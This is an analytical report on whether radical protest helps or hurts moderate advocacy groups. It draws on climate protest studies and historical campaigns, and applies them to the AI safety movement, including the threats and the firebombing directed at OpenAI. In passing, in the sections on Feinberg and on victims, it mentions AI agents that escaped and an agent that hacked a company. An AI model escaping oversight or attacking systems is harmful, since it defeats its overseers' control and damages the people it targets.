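In May 2023, more people supported a ban on licences than opposed it, but by July more people opposed it. Conservative voters accounted for most of the change, and Berglund and colleagues think the Conservative government's arguments about energy security persuaded them. By February 2025, opinion had returned to about where it had been in May 2023.

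The Labour Party, which had promised to ban new oil and gas licences, won the 2024 election and kept the policy. Just Stop Oil announced in March 2025 that it had achieved its demand and would stop its disruptive protests. Berglund and colleagues say it is impossible to know whether the parties would have taken different positions without the campaign. The campaign clearly made the issue more prominent, which gave Labour a reason to oppose new licences but also gave the Conservatives a reason to campaign for them.

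The clearest policy change was tougher laws on protest, which ministers justified by citing Just Stop Oil. In July 2024, a court sentenced five of the group's members to four or five years in prison. In Berglund and colleagues' own survey, which didn't mention Just Stop Oil in the question, only 29% supported prison for disruptive but non-violent protest. In a later survey specifically about the group's members, a majority welcomed the harsh sentences. Laws like these also restrict moderate groups that might want to hold slow marches on roads.

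### A German study over several years

The motorway survey covered only two weeks. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) followed a similar pair of groups for much longer. Fridays for Future, the school strike movement, mostly held authorised marches, while Last Generation blocked traffic and vandalised property. The researchers used a language model to rate how favourable 2,376 news articles and 225,121 reader comments were towards Fridays for Future.

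To separate the effect of radical protest from that of climate protest in general, the researchers compared what happened after a month with more coverage of Last Generation with what happened after a month with more coverage of Fridays for Future. For every ten extra articles, the odds of more favourable coverage of Fridays for Future were 20% higher if the articles had been about Last Generation than if they had been about Fridays for Future.

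Coverage of Fridays for Future became less favourable after journalists had written a lot about the group, and stayed about the same after they had written a lot about Last Generation. The moderate group therefore gained mainly by avoiding overexposure, although the result looks like an effect of contrast with the more radical one.

Readers' reactions depended on their newspaper. Almost all the comments came from Die Zeit, which leans left, and Die Welt, which leans right. For every ten recent articles about Last Generation, the odds of a more favourable comment about Fridays for Future rose by 7% in Die Zeit and fell by 5% in Die Welt. People who comment on newspaper websites are more opinionated than most, but they are also the kind of people who write to politicians.

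None of the gains lasted. Over the long run, 100 articles about Last Generation raised the odds of a favourable comment in Die Zeit by 7%, compared with 14% for 100 articles about Fridays for Future. A radical flank may therefore help moderates among sympathisers for a month but still do less for them than years of ordinary publicity would.

### Money, votes and revolutions

The idea of a radical flank effect comes from the sociologist Herbert Haines, who studied the American civil rights movement. According to Waging Nonviolence (2022), he examined donations to seven major civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970. White donors gave more to moderate organisations such as the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People as other groups became more radical. Haines saw no sign of the white backlash that many people assumed had happened.

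"Radical" is a relative term, and Social Change Lab's summary of Haines puts Martin Luther King's organisation on the radical side. Donors' motives also aren't clear from the totals. Some may have liked the moderates more by comparison, while others may have been frightened and wanted to strengthen the people they could negotiate with. Simpson and colleagues add a general problem with historical cases: activists sometimes turn to radical tactics because a moderate rival is already attracting more support. Radical activity and support for moderates would then rise together even if the radicals had done nothing to help the moderates.

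The political scientist Omar Wasow studied how protests in the same period affected votes. He found that peaceful protests helped the cause, while violent ones shifted news coverage and political debate from "civil rights" towards "social control" and moved white voters towards the Republicans. He estimated that this was probably enough to change the result of the 1968 presidential election. His findings are compatible with Haines's, because the moderate organisations could raise more money in the same years that the cause lost an election.

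Evidence from other elections is mixed. Social Change Lab reported in 2025 that disruptive climate protests in the UK, Sweden and Germany could move voting intentions towards parties with stronger climate policies. But Dasch and colleagues cite research in which the Green Party got fewer votes in places near environmental sabotage. Violence and sabotage may lose votes even if blocking a road does not. If so, moderates have an awkward choice, because the experiments that found the largest gains for them involved violent radicals.

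Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock studied the most extreme kind of radical flank, an armed group fighting for the same goal as a nonviolent campaign. They compared 106 mass nonviolent campaigns, most of which tried to bring down a government, and found that an armed flank made no significant difference, on average, to whether a campaign succeeded. Campaigns with an armed flank tended to have fewer participants. Violence may have frightened people away, but members of small and struggling campaigns may also be more likely to take up arms. Other researchers have linked radical flanks both to faster progress and to more repression of everyone involved, including moderates. A campaign for AI regulation in a democracy is so unlike an uprising that all of this is weak evidence about how radical groups would affect it.

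### When do moderates gain?

In the studies where radical groups helped moderate ones, people knew that the moderate group existed and could tell it apart from the radical one. The groups also differed in their tactics, and a difference in demands alone wasn't enough. The clearest gains were among audiences who already had some sympathy with the cause, and researchers measured those gains within minutes or weeks.

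Simpson and colleagues expect the effect to grow when moderates publicly distance themselves from the radicals, and to shrink or even reverse when opponents persuade the public that the two are one group. British ministers tried to link Labour with Just Stop Oil in this way. The energy secretary, Grant Shapps, called Labour the "political wing of Just Stop Oil", and newspapers wrote about Dale Vince, a businessman who had given money to both Labour and Just Stop Oil.

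Academics who study protest also think that public opinion about the issue matters. In Apollo Surveys' *Social Change and Protests* (2023), 69% of 120 experts thought disruptive tactics were effective for issues with high public awareness and support, such as climate change. Only 30% thought so for issues with high awareness but low support, such as opposition to vaccination. The gap is large, though the experts were judging overall effectiveness and many of them study movements they sympathise with.

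Radical and moderate groups could share a message while keeping their organisations and conduct clearly separate. *How (radical) protest affects publics*, a post on the University of Hamburg's Climate Matters blog, advises them to emphasise similar grievances, so that the radicals attract attention and the moderates can make use of it. The experiments by Simpson and colleagues are at least consistent with this advice, since the moderates gained most when both groups had moderate demands and differed only in tactics.

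### Leicht's doubts about AI

Anton Leicht accepts that activists can help moderates if people see the two as clearly distinct. He doubts that this is true of AI safety's moderates. Hardly anyone outside a small expert audience knows the field, he argues, so a visible protest movement would define it for everyone else. Funding also links policy organisations to protest groups, which makes it easy for opponents to blame one for the other. His example is Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur whose downfall damaged AI safety's reputation even though it wasn't mainly about AI.

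Moderate groups can benefit from a radical group even if they were previously unknown. Those in the experiments were invented, and they often gained support, but the researchers made every participant read about them. Someone who sees a blockade on the evening news may never come across a moderate AI policy group, and so can't compare it with the protesters. Friends of the Earth already had the support of half the British public before the gantry protests, and no AI safety organisation is close to that. Leicht is probably right that AI moderates would gain little among the general public.

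None of these experiments tested legislators, whom most of the moderates want to persuade. One moderate group, ControlAI, has briefed hundreds of lawmakers, who can now compare it with the protesters outside OpenAI's offices. The contrast may make a careful briefing more attractive to them, or they may worry about voters who can't tell the two groups apart.

Feinberg's team draws nearly the opposite conclusion to Leicht about obscure causes. According to the Rotman School of Management, where Feinberg works, the researchers think a little-known movement might consider more extreme action at first, then become more moderate to keep and build support. They didn't test this suggestion, which is about getting attention. It also suits AI less well now than it would have in 2023, because data centres, layoffs and escaped agents have already made AI a prominent issue without a radical flank.

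There is good evidence for the funding ties. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that wealthy tech donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the movement's nonprofits over the past decade, and PauseAI shares its largest funder with more professional campaigns. But PauseAI keeps its protests lawful, and a shared funder is more dangerous when one recipient blocks doors or does worse.

None of these studies tested what people think when they learn that two groups share a funder. The closest is Dasch and colleagues' American experiment, in which readers learned that the groups had once been a single organisation. The moderates didn't reliably gain support, but they didn't lose any either.

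Labour's opponents attacked it for sharing a donor with Just Stop Oil, but Labour still won the next election. Almost everyone in Britain already had an opinion about Labour, so the link was unlikely to change many minds. A funding tie matters most when people know nothing else about an organisation, as with a policy institute that most of them are hearing about for the first time, so Leicht's two points reinforce each other.

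His argument supports the fairly modest conclusion that AI safety's moderates shouldn't fund or encourage a radical flank in the hope of looking good beside it. The evidence that a flank would seriously damage them is weaker. The experiments repeatedly found gains or no change for moderate groups, and the clearest losses were in the comments of a right-leaning German newspaper whose readers were already hostile. AI has no equivalent audience in the US yet, because most voters in both parties want regulation. If AI became a partisan issue, the side that opposed regulation would have a reason to treat every protester as a spokesperson for the whole movement.

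### Extreme tactics and careless words

Nearly all of this research concerns what activists do, while much of the worry about AI advocates, especially new recruits, is about what they say, such as an invented statistic, a confident date for the end of the world, or a video that gets an experiment wrong. An early version of the 2020 paper *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* included "inflammatory rhetoric" in its definition of extreme tactics, alongside blocking traffic and damaging property. That is about as close as these studies come to examining what activists say, and inflammatory rhetoric can be accurate.

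The results on radical demands are somewhat reassuring about advocates who are extreme but honest. A group that wanted to end all fossil fuel use within a year lost support, but the moderate group beside it did not. Similarly, an advocate who sincerely says that AI will probably kill everyone and that governments should ban it may mainly reduce their own support.

Contrast helps moderates by making their behaviour look milder, but false claims could work differently. A viewer who discovers that one video about AI was wrong has no obvious reason to find the next one more believable, and may doubt it too. Chong and Druckman's finding that weak arguments can backfire is consistent with this, although nobody had lied to their participants. Funders who pay for independent creators therefore can't use the radical flank research to predict how far the damage from an inaccurate video will spread.

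## How did earlier movements divide central control from local freedom?

Experiments on protest measure reactions within minutes, and even the longer surveys rarely cover more than a few years. Changing the law can take decades, so evidence on whether central control works in the long run has to come from history.

### Gamson's 53 groups

The sociologist William Gamson made the best-known attempt to measure which kinds of groups succeed. In *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), he studied 53 American groups that had challenged somebody in power between 1800 and 1945. According to a textbook chapter, *The Outcomes of Social Movements*, he drew them at random from hundreds, so his sample included many failures. He recorded whether each group's opponent came to accept it as a legitimate representative of some set of people, and whether those people gained new advantages. About 58% of the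 groups achieved at least one of the two.

Gamson found that groups with a single issue, a central leadership and a formal organisation did better. He defined a formal organisation as one with a written constitution, a membership list and at least three internal levels. About 43% of the groups he studied formally split, and those groups did worse. Kretschmer's *Conflict and Factionalism in Peace Movements* reports that Gamson also found centralised groups were best at avoiding splits.

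Other researchers reanalysed Gamson's published data and got more mixed results, which weakens the case for message discipline. *Was It Worth the Effort?* (Giugni, 1998) reviews their work. Steedly and Foley found that the most important factor was whether a group wanted to replace its opponents or only to change what they did. Allies, unity and limited goals also helped. Mirowsky and Ross found that central leadership and formal organisation helped groups to gain acceptance but not new advantages. A group with an obvious leader is easier to invite to a meeting, but the meeting may not lead to a law, as ControlAI has found with the British government.

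Jack Goldstone went further, finding that organisation and tactics had no effect on success and that groups tended to win when the whole country was in crisis. Gamson disputed this, and they argued partly over statistical questions that 53 cases are too few to settle. *The outcomes of social movements*, an earlier review (Giugni, 1994), lists other problems, such as the large share of trade unions in the sample and the possibility that one group's success depended on another's.

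The finding on splits is also hard to interpret. Kretschmer points out that people notice quarrels more when a movement is in decline, and that popular movements split too, because there is enough money and enthusiasm to support the new groups. Some of the splits that seem to make movements lose may therefore happen because the movements were already losing.

Gamson studied organisations, not whole movements, so even if he was right, his results would also fit a movement of thirty disciplined groups that all disagreed with one another. His results are a reason for PauseAI to have clear rules and a leader, but they don't show that PauseAI should say the same thing as ControlAI.

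### British abolition: a narrow ask and unruly supporters

A committee of 12 men, nine of them Quakers, founded the Society for the Abolition of the Slave Trade in London in May 1787. Granville Sharp, one of the founders, wanted the society to oppose slavery itself, but according to Harmer's chronology of the campaign, the others refused. They deliberately chose the narrower goal of stopping British ships from carrying slaves, without challenging slavery on the plantations.

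The committee had much less control over everything else. *The mobilisation of public opinion against the slave trade and slavery* (Jones, 1998) says the committee wrote to about 130 "country correspondents", mostly Quakers and business contacts, and sent them pamphlets. The committee hoped for petitions to Parliament eventually but didn't call for any that year. According to *The Breakthrough 1787–92*, it thought the time "was not yet ripe".

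Supporters in Manchester went ahead in December. They raised their own petition, spent almost £130 on printing their resolutions in newspapers across Britain and Ireland, and asked the mayor or chief magistrate of every large town to organise a petition there too. Parliament received more than 100 petitions within months. The London committee, which had barely used newspapers before, adopted Manchester's methods and later hired the same newspaper agent.

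Historians disagree about whether London or Manchester deserves more credit for the popular campaign against the slave trade. Seymour Drescher thinks Manchester turned a low-key London lobby into a popular movement. In *The London Committee and mobilization of public opinion against the slave trade*, Oldfield (1992) argues that the committee was central to the campaign's early success and gave popular feeling its political shape. Jones, whose position is in between, shows that Manchester consulted London and relied on groundwork by Quakers, but thinks London followed Manchester in calling for petitions.

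The drawback of this freedom was that the petitions of 1788 asked for different things. Wakefield wanted regulation of the trade first and abolition "in due time". The City of London wanted an inquiry. A Sheffield newspaper promoted the town's petition by announcing that the time had come to free the slaves, which the committee had decided not to ask for. Jones blames these differences partly on the committee, whose own pamphlets had been vague. The committee spent much of the year denying that it wanted emancipation.

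Parliament then passed a modest law that limited how many slaves a ship could carry. James Currie, an abolitionist in Liverpool, had feared such a measure would divert public enthusiasm that might otherwise have ended the whole trade. Having got some regulation, Wakefield didn't petition again in 1792. Leicht expects politicians to placate an AI movement in much the same way.

However, the central committee made mistakes of its own. When the government ordered an inquiry in February 1788, it stopped encouraging public activity and turned to collecting evidence. Only 14 of the petitions had reached the Commons by then. During the three years of hearings that followed, the planters and merchants organised their own petitions. The abolitionists lost the vote in April 1791 by 163 to 88.

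A pamphlet that the committee hadn't commissioned revived the campaign. In it, William Fox, a Baptist writer, told readers that they shared the guilt for slavery whenever they ate West Indian sugar, and that they could stop eating it without waiting for Parliament. One printer alone produced 70,000 copies by the end of 1791. Thomas Clarkson, the committee's travelling organiser, estimated that 300,000 people gave up sugar. They included many women, who couldn't sign the petitions, and some children.

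The committee never formally endorsed the boycott, but it stayed closely connected to it. The printer of those 70,000 copies was a committee member, and Clarkson, writing as a private individual, urged correspondents to order the pamphlet by the thousand. This let the committee benefit from the boycott without having to defend it in Parliament. Some boycotters made claims far more extreme than anything the committee would have published. Andrew Burns, for instance, wrote that a slave's half-burned body had been found in a cask of rum. Jones doesn't record whether such claims embarrassed the committee.

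The boycott did little lasting damage to the sugar trade. Jones thinks its main effect was to recruit people for the next round of petitions, which organizers in London planned in secret. Instructions that Clarkson probably wrote told local gentlemen to hand out the evidence as if acting purely from a sense of duty, and to keep quiet about the petitions that would follow. People signed willingly, but the petitions were less spontaneous than they looked, and a modern opponent would call this astroturfing.

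This time the committee made the petitions' demands more consistent. Parliament received 519 petitions, with perhaps 390,000 signatures. Petitions open to a town's ordinary inhabitants rose from about 50 in 1788 to nearly 430. So the campaign was largest when the London committee had the most control over the demands and timing, and the least over who spoke and what reasons they gave.

The Commons voted in 1792 to end the slave trade gradually, but the House of Lords delayed. Britain went to war with revolutionary France the next year, and popular campaigns began to look dangerous. The committee met only twice a year from 1795 to 1797. Parliament banned much of the trade in 1806, as a wartime measure against Britain's rivals, and abolished it in 1807. The petitions had made abolition respectable, but insiders took the last steps, using a very different argument.

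Slavery itself continued in the colonies until the 1830s. Jones finds that in the later campaign to end it, it was supporters outside London who refused to compromise. So if a movement lets its local groups grow strong, they may eventually decide what it demands.

### The nuclear freeze: one demand, thousands of voices

The American campaign to freeze nuclear weapons came closer than abolition to a deliberate division of labour. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst, wrote a short call for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Local groups could take this demand to a town meeting or put it on a ballot without asking permission. They could also give whatever reasons they liked, so doctors described what a bomb would do to their city and clergy talked about sin.

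The single demand was partly a response to problems in an earlier coalition. Kretschmer describes the Mobilization for Survival, which peace groups helped to set up in 1977. Local campaigners joined because they opposed nuclear power stations, soon became the majority and attracted most of the media coverage. The coalition widened its aims to match, and the older groups, who cared about weapons and war, complained that the newcomers had no coherent plan. This closely resembles the movement capture Leicht imagines, except that the local issue was power stations rather than data centres.

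The freeze campaign avoided that problem for a few years and grew very fast. About a million people gathered in New York in June 1982, and voters backed the freeze in most of the states that held a referendum that autumn. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149.

Irreplaceable, which modeled its AI walkout on the campaign, tells its supporters that after the New York march "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink". The dates don't fit this claim very well. President Reagan had opened talks on medium-range missiles in November 1981 and proposed cuts to long-range ones in May 1982, a month before the march. Relations then got worse. The US began to station new missiles in Europe in late 1983, and the Soviet Union walked out of the talks. The two countries didn't agree to scrap their medium-range missiles until December 1987, more than two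 and a half years after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power and well after the freeze campaign had peaked.

A weaker version of the claim is more plausible. *The Outcomes of Social Movements* says the campaign failed to stop the arms race but put arms control on Reagan's agenda and softened his attitude to the Soviet Union, probably because he could see how popular the freeze was. The movement was already large by the spring of 1982, so it may have influenced his proposal that May even though the march couldn't have. Its influence on Moscow is harder to show. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista has argued that Western scientists influenced Soviet arms policy through their Soviet colleagues, but that influence owed little to crowds in New York.

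The simple demand also let members of Congress support the freeze in general while still voting for particular weapons. The House resolution was not binding, and within weeks the House voted to fund the new MX missile. In 1984 Reagan won 49 states, as voters' attention moved to the economy.

The short demand for a "nuclear freeze" didn't keep the activists together either. They had agreed on those words but not on what should come next. Moderates wanted a limited campaign of lobbying and elections, while older peace groups thought the arms race was only a symptom of a deeper problem. Some radicals broke into secure sites, hammered on weapons and poured their own blood over them. Kretschmer writes that progress stalled and distrust grew as the factions struggled for control.

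In the 1950s, many Americans joined the movement against the bomb because nuclear tests were spreading radioactive fallout. The 1963 test ban treaty moved those tests underground, and the movement largely disbanded, although the weapons remained. If people join the AI safety movement because of a visible problem, they might also leave once a law deals with it.

### Same-sex marriage: a tested frame

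In November 2008, Californians voted by 52% to 48% for Proposition 8, which ended same-sex marriage in the state. Each side had spent about $40 million. Opponents of the measure ran advertisements that were mostly about fairness and discrimination and rarely showed a gay couple. Supporters warned parents about what children would learn at school.

Freedom to Marry, which the lawyer Evan Wolfson founded in 2003, worked with state campaigns and the think tank Third Way to find out what had gone wrong. They found that many undecided voters thought straight couples married for love but gay couples married for legal rights and benefits. Talking about rights reinforced that belief. The partners chose a message about love and commitment, and in 2011 launched Why Marriage Matters, a public education campaign that state groups could adapt.

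The campaign for same-sex marriage controlled how its case was framed more tightly than the abolitionists or the freeze campaign ever tried to, but it used local speakers. Advertisements featured couples, grandparents, clergy and Republicans from the state where they ran, and volunteers in Maine spent years talking to voters at their doors. The organisers hardly controlled tactics. In 2009 a new group hired two famous lawyers to challenge Proposition 8 in federal court, although established gay rights organisations thought it was too early and feared a defeat that would bind every state. The lawsuit restored same-sex marriage in California in 2013, on narrow legal grounds.

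In November 2012, voters in Maine, Maryland and Washington approved same-sex marriage, and voters in Minnesota rejected a constitutional ban. Supporters had lost nearly every statewide vote before that. In 2015 the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide.

Factors other than the new message may also have helped win the 2012 votes. President Obama had endorsed same-sex marriage that May, the campaigns had more money than their opponents, and the four states were fairly liberal. Maine allows the best comparison, since its voters had rejected same-sex marriage in 2009. The share of votes in favour rose from 47% in 2009 to about 53% in 2012, while support in Gallup's national polls rose by about ten points. There is therefore no sign that the message did better in Maine than the national trend, but this doesn't show that it failed, because turnout in the two elections was very different.

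In 2015 *Science* retracted a study that had seemed to offer stronger evidence on how much the speaker matters. The study, published the year before, reported that a short conversation with a gay canvasser changed people's views on same-sex marriage for months. Joshua Kalla and other researchers had found signs that the data were invented.

Much of the persuasion was probably beyond any organisation's control. Millions of gay people came out to their families and colleagues, many of whom changed their minds without seeing a tested advertisement. The message may have worked because it described people voters already knew.

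### The climate bill: insiders without a base

People who warn against relying on insiders usually cite the American climate bill of 2009 and 2010. In 2007, large environmental groups and companies such as General Electric and Duke Energy formed a partnership to agree on a law that both could support. They wanted a cap on emissions, with permits that companies could trade. The House passed a version by 219 to 212 in June 2009, but the Senate never voted on it, and Senate Democratic leaders gave up in July 2010.

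In a 2013 report, the political scientist Theda Skocpol argued that the partnership had negotiated with the wrong people. Its members assumed that if business agreed, enough Republicans would follow. But Republican voters and activists were turning against climate policy, and Republican politicians had more to fear from them than from General Electric. The environmental groups had no comparable network of local supporters to push back. Their public advertising aimed for general goodwill, and the bill was too long and complicated for most people to defend.

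Skocpol compared the climate campaign with the one for health reform, which passed in March 2010. A national coalition had spent years organising unions and community groups in most states around shared principles for health reform. For the next climate bill, she suggested returning the money from permits to every citizen, so that ordinary people would have something to fight for. She wanted local organisation around a common policy that members could explain, rather than many uncoordinated voices.

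Her critics thought she blamed the environmentalists too much. Joe Romm, a physicist who wrote a prominent climate blog, put more blame on Obama, who never pressed hard for the bill, and on the fossil fuel industry's campaign against it. The bill also needed 60 votes in the Senate during a deep recession, and some Democrats from coal states opposed it. Health reform only just passed, with no Republican votes. A larger movement might have saved the climate bill, but it would have had to win over senators whose states stood to lose money.

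Congress passed a major climate law in 2022, after several years of much more active youth protest. Only Democrats voted for it, and Republicans repealed many of its tax credits in 2025. Mobilising supporters evidently doesn't solve partisanship, and may make it worse.

### Which lessons carry over to AI?

None of these campaigns faced the same situation as the AI safety movement, and the differences affect which lessons are useful.

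| Campaign | Time | Visible victims | Ask | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British abolition | 20 years to end the trade, 51 to end slavery | Yes, mostly overseas | Stable for 20 years, then wider | Rich, with allies in Parliament |
| Nuclear freeze | Faded after about four years without a law | Few; the main danger lay in the future | Stable, but needed a rival's agreement | The government and the arms industry |
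| Same-sex marriage | 12 years from Freedom to Marry's founding | Yes, in most families | Stable and easy to define | Organised, but often outspent by 2012 |
| Climate bill | Three years from partnership to defeat | Few whom voters linked to climate change | Stable aim, complicated bill | Rich, with allies in both parties |

Time is the most obvious problem. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, told Transformer that abolitionists had changed the public's mind "very quickly" and that this should give AI campaigners hope. He is right about public opinion, since the campaign got its 390,000 signatures in only five years, but the law took another 15. Many people in the AI safety movement think they have less time than that. Testing messages and building local branches both take years. If a crisis comes first, as Goldstone's results suggest it might, the groups that already have supporters and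 a draft bill will be in the best position.

The marriage campaign's success with a tested frame probably applies least to AI safety, because voters knew gay people personally and human extinction has no victims they could know. Slavery's victims were mostly far from Britain, but Animal Charity Evaluators, a charity that compares animal groups, notes in its study of abolitionism that former slaves such as Olaudah Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano could describe slavery to British audiences. AI already has some victims, including Adam Raine's family and the company that an escaped agent hacked. They can speak powerfully about present harms, but somebody still has to explain why those harms make a catastrophe more likely.

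Of the earlier movements, the nuclear freeze campaign most closely resembles the AI safety movement. Its supporters feared a disaster that hadn't happened yet, and they asked two rival powers to stop together. Leicht fears that AI safety demands will go out of date, but the freeze's demand didn't, because "stop testing, producing and deploying" applied to new missiles as well as old ones. However, satellites could count missile silos, while inspectors would find it much harder to see what a data centre is training. The freeze also never became law, so it is a precedent for fast growth and indirect influence.

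British abolitionists also faced wealthy opponents. The planters and slave merchants were at least as well connected in their day as the AI companies are now. When Parliament abolished slavery in 1833, it paid the slave owners £20 million in compensation, an enormous sum at the time. No AI campaign has proposed compensating the companies or their investors, and doing so would cost far more.

### Why winners mislead

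People mostly study abolition and same-sex marriage because those movements won. Suppose 80 movements used one agreed message, 20 let everybody speak freely, and a tenth of each kind succeeded. Discipline would have made no difference, but a historian who looked only at the winners would find eight disciplined movements and two free ones, and might conclude that discipline works.

Histories of successful movements also tend to attribute their success to what the campaigners did deliberately. Clarkson wrote the first major history of abolition, and scholars still rely on it. But Christopher Brown, interviewed in Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, thinks the American Revolution and its aftermath created the conditions for the British campaign. The same committee, with the same pamphlets, might have achieved very little 20 years earlier.

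Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing cases for other reasons. Sentience Institute's *Social Movement Case Studies Methodology* recommends picking movements that resemble the one that needs advice, in its case movements for farmed animals and possibly sentient AI. Drawing on five such studies, the institute's *Key Lessons From Social Movement History* advises very new movements to build a credible, professional core first and try a wider range of tactics later, when good opportunities arise. The AI safety movement has roughly followed that order, mostly without planning to. But five cases can't show that the order matters. The freeze and the climate bill failed, but they are famous and got much further than most campaigns. Gamson's random sample protects best against this bias, but the researchers who reanalysed it disagreed about whether organisation mattered at all.

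## Have extreme or careless advocates damaged AI policy work?

The AI safety movement is too young for anyone to study it as Gamson studied his 53 groups, but it has already had several of the embarrassments that Leicht and others warned about. They involve violence, inflammatory language, false or weak claims, and the appearance of manufactured public support. Each has hurt particular people or groups, but it is much harder to show that any has stopped a law the movement wanted. Most of the evidence for that is anecdotal.

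### The lockdown at OpenAI

On 21 November 2025, OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside their offices. According to WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, a message on the company's internal chat said that a man from Stop AI had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees". The company told employees to take off their badges when they left and avoid clothes with its logo. The man was Sam Kirchner, 27, who had co-founded Stop AI the year before. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that callers told the police he had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people".

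Stop AI said that earlier that week Kirchner had assaulted a member who refused him access to the group's money, and that he had renounced nonviolence. The group expelled him and told the police that he might be a danger to AI developers. On the morning of the lockdown, members found his home unlocked and empty. He missed a court hearing that day, and a judge issued a warrant for his arrest. He was still missing in April 2026, and nobody is known to have come to harm.

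Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and longtime critic of AI "doomers", used the case to argue that talk of imminent doom can radicalise vulnerable people. Her Techdirt article, *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* (2025), collects public statements by Stop AI's founders. Kirchner had wanted a prosecutor to charge OpenAI's executives with the attempted murder of eight billion people. In September 2024 his co-founder, Guido Reichstadter, wrote that if people took precautions in proportion to the danger, many AGI developers "would have a bullet put through their head".

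These quotations are strong evidence about Stop AI, which had four full-time members and about 15 part-time volunteers. They are weaker evidence about everyone else, and Weiss-Blatt told her readers not to confuse Stop AI with PauseAI or ControlAI. But she also blamed more prominent people, above all Eliezer Yudkowsky, for setting the tone.

PauseAI US replied that it had never worked with Stop AI, though it acknowledged organising one protest with Kirchner before Stop AI began. Stop AI was less careful in its own statement, which condemned what Kirchner had done but ended with a message to him that included "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the message was badly misjudged on a day when hundreds of people feared he might attack them.

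### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. It set an outside gate on fire but injured nobody. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. Prosecutors say he had hit the glass doors with a chair and announced that he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. They also say he was carrying a document called "Your Last Warning", which argued for killing the heads of AI companies and listed names and addresses (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026).

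These are allegations. Federal prosecutors have charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, a legal category that includes firebombs. Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* reports that he also faces eight state charges, including two counts of attempted murder. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May. His lawyer called the case "a property crime at best" in Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026), and later said the defendant had been suffering from acute psychosis. In July a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

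The accused had a slight connection to the movement. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that he joined the group's public Discord chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators flagged one as ambiguous and warned him. He held no role in PauseAI and attended none of its events. In December 2025, he posted that it was "time to actually act". He had also joined Stop AI's forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI says that it told him yes and that he then stopped posting.

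Opponents quickly blamed the movement's ideas. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, told "doomers" to look at "what they have helped incite", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). He said condemning the attack wasn't enough, because it was the "logical outcome" of the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, asked the country to reflect on its "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI.

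Altman first pointed to journalism, writing that he had underestimated "the power of words and narratives" in reference to a critical New Yorker investigation that he called incendiary. Feiner's *The attacks on Sam Altman are a warning for the AI world* recounts that he later said he regretted the word. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that some criticism of AI was "not necessarily responsible". Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, publicly objected to treating all critics as doomers, though he softened his view of Lehane's remarks after reading them in full.

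The movement's organisations all condemned the attack, some within hours. Anthony Aguirre called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). Agustín Covarrubias of Kairos, a nonprofit that helps people work on AI risk, didn't think it was fair to blame the AI safety community. But he said people can misread arguments about such high stakes as a justification for extreme action, so preventing radicalisation has to be "an active, ongoing effort".

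The best-documented harm was to PauseAI US. Its leader, Holly Elmore, was flying to Washington to prepare a peaceful demonstration and meet members of Congress when the attack happened. When she landed, reporters wanted to know about the suspect. She told Goldman that she had to alternate between the work she was proud of and being "really smeared".

Elmore's group is among the most disciplined in the movement. It vets volunteers, controls its messaging and turns away protest signs with pictures of blood on them. None of this helped, because the suspect had posted on an open server run by the separate international PauseAI. Message discipline can't stop a stranger from joining a public forum, though it can keep a spokesperson from saying something reckless.

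Many people outside the movement weren't shocked by the attack. Transformer found Instagram users, often posting under their full names, asking where to contribute to the suspect's bail, and others making jokes about cocktails. Some compared him with Luigi Mangione, who is accused of killing the head of a health insurance company in 2024. People who comment on such posts don't represent the public, but their reaction gives some reason to doubt the fear that one attack would turn the public against AI's critics. It also suggests a different danger, that a broader movement will attract people who approve of violence more than its founders do.

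### Inflammatory language

The most famous example of alarming language about AI is still an article Yudkowsky wrote for Time in March 2023, a week after the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful AI systems. He thought six months was far too little. He wrote that if somebody built a too-powerful AI under present conditions, he expected every human and all other life on Earth to die. He called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs and said governments should be willing to enforce it by bombing a rogue data centre.

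Critics often shortened this to "Yudkowsky wants to bomb data centres". He was proposing that states enforce an international agreement, as they sometimes do with nuclear programmes, and he has said that he opposes violence by individuals. But readers had to follow the whole argument to see the difference, and most people encountered it as a headline or a joke. When a Fox News reporter asked the White House press secretary about the prediction that everyone would die, people in the briefing room laughed.

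Within eight months of the Time article, President Biden had signed an executive order on AI, and the British government had held a summit on AI safety and set up an institute to test models. These events don't show that the article helped, because the success of ChatGPT and the statements by eminent scientists probably mattered much more than anything in Time. But they make it hard to argue that the article stopped governments from acting on AI.

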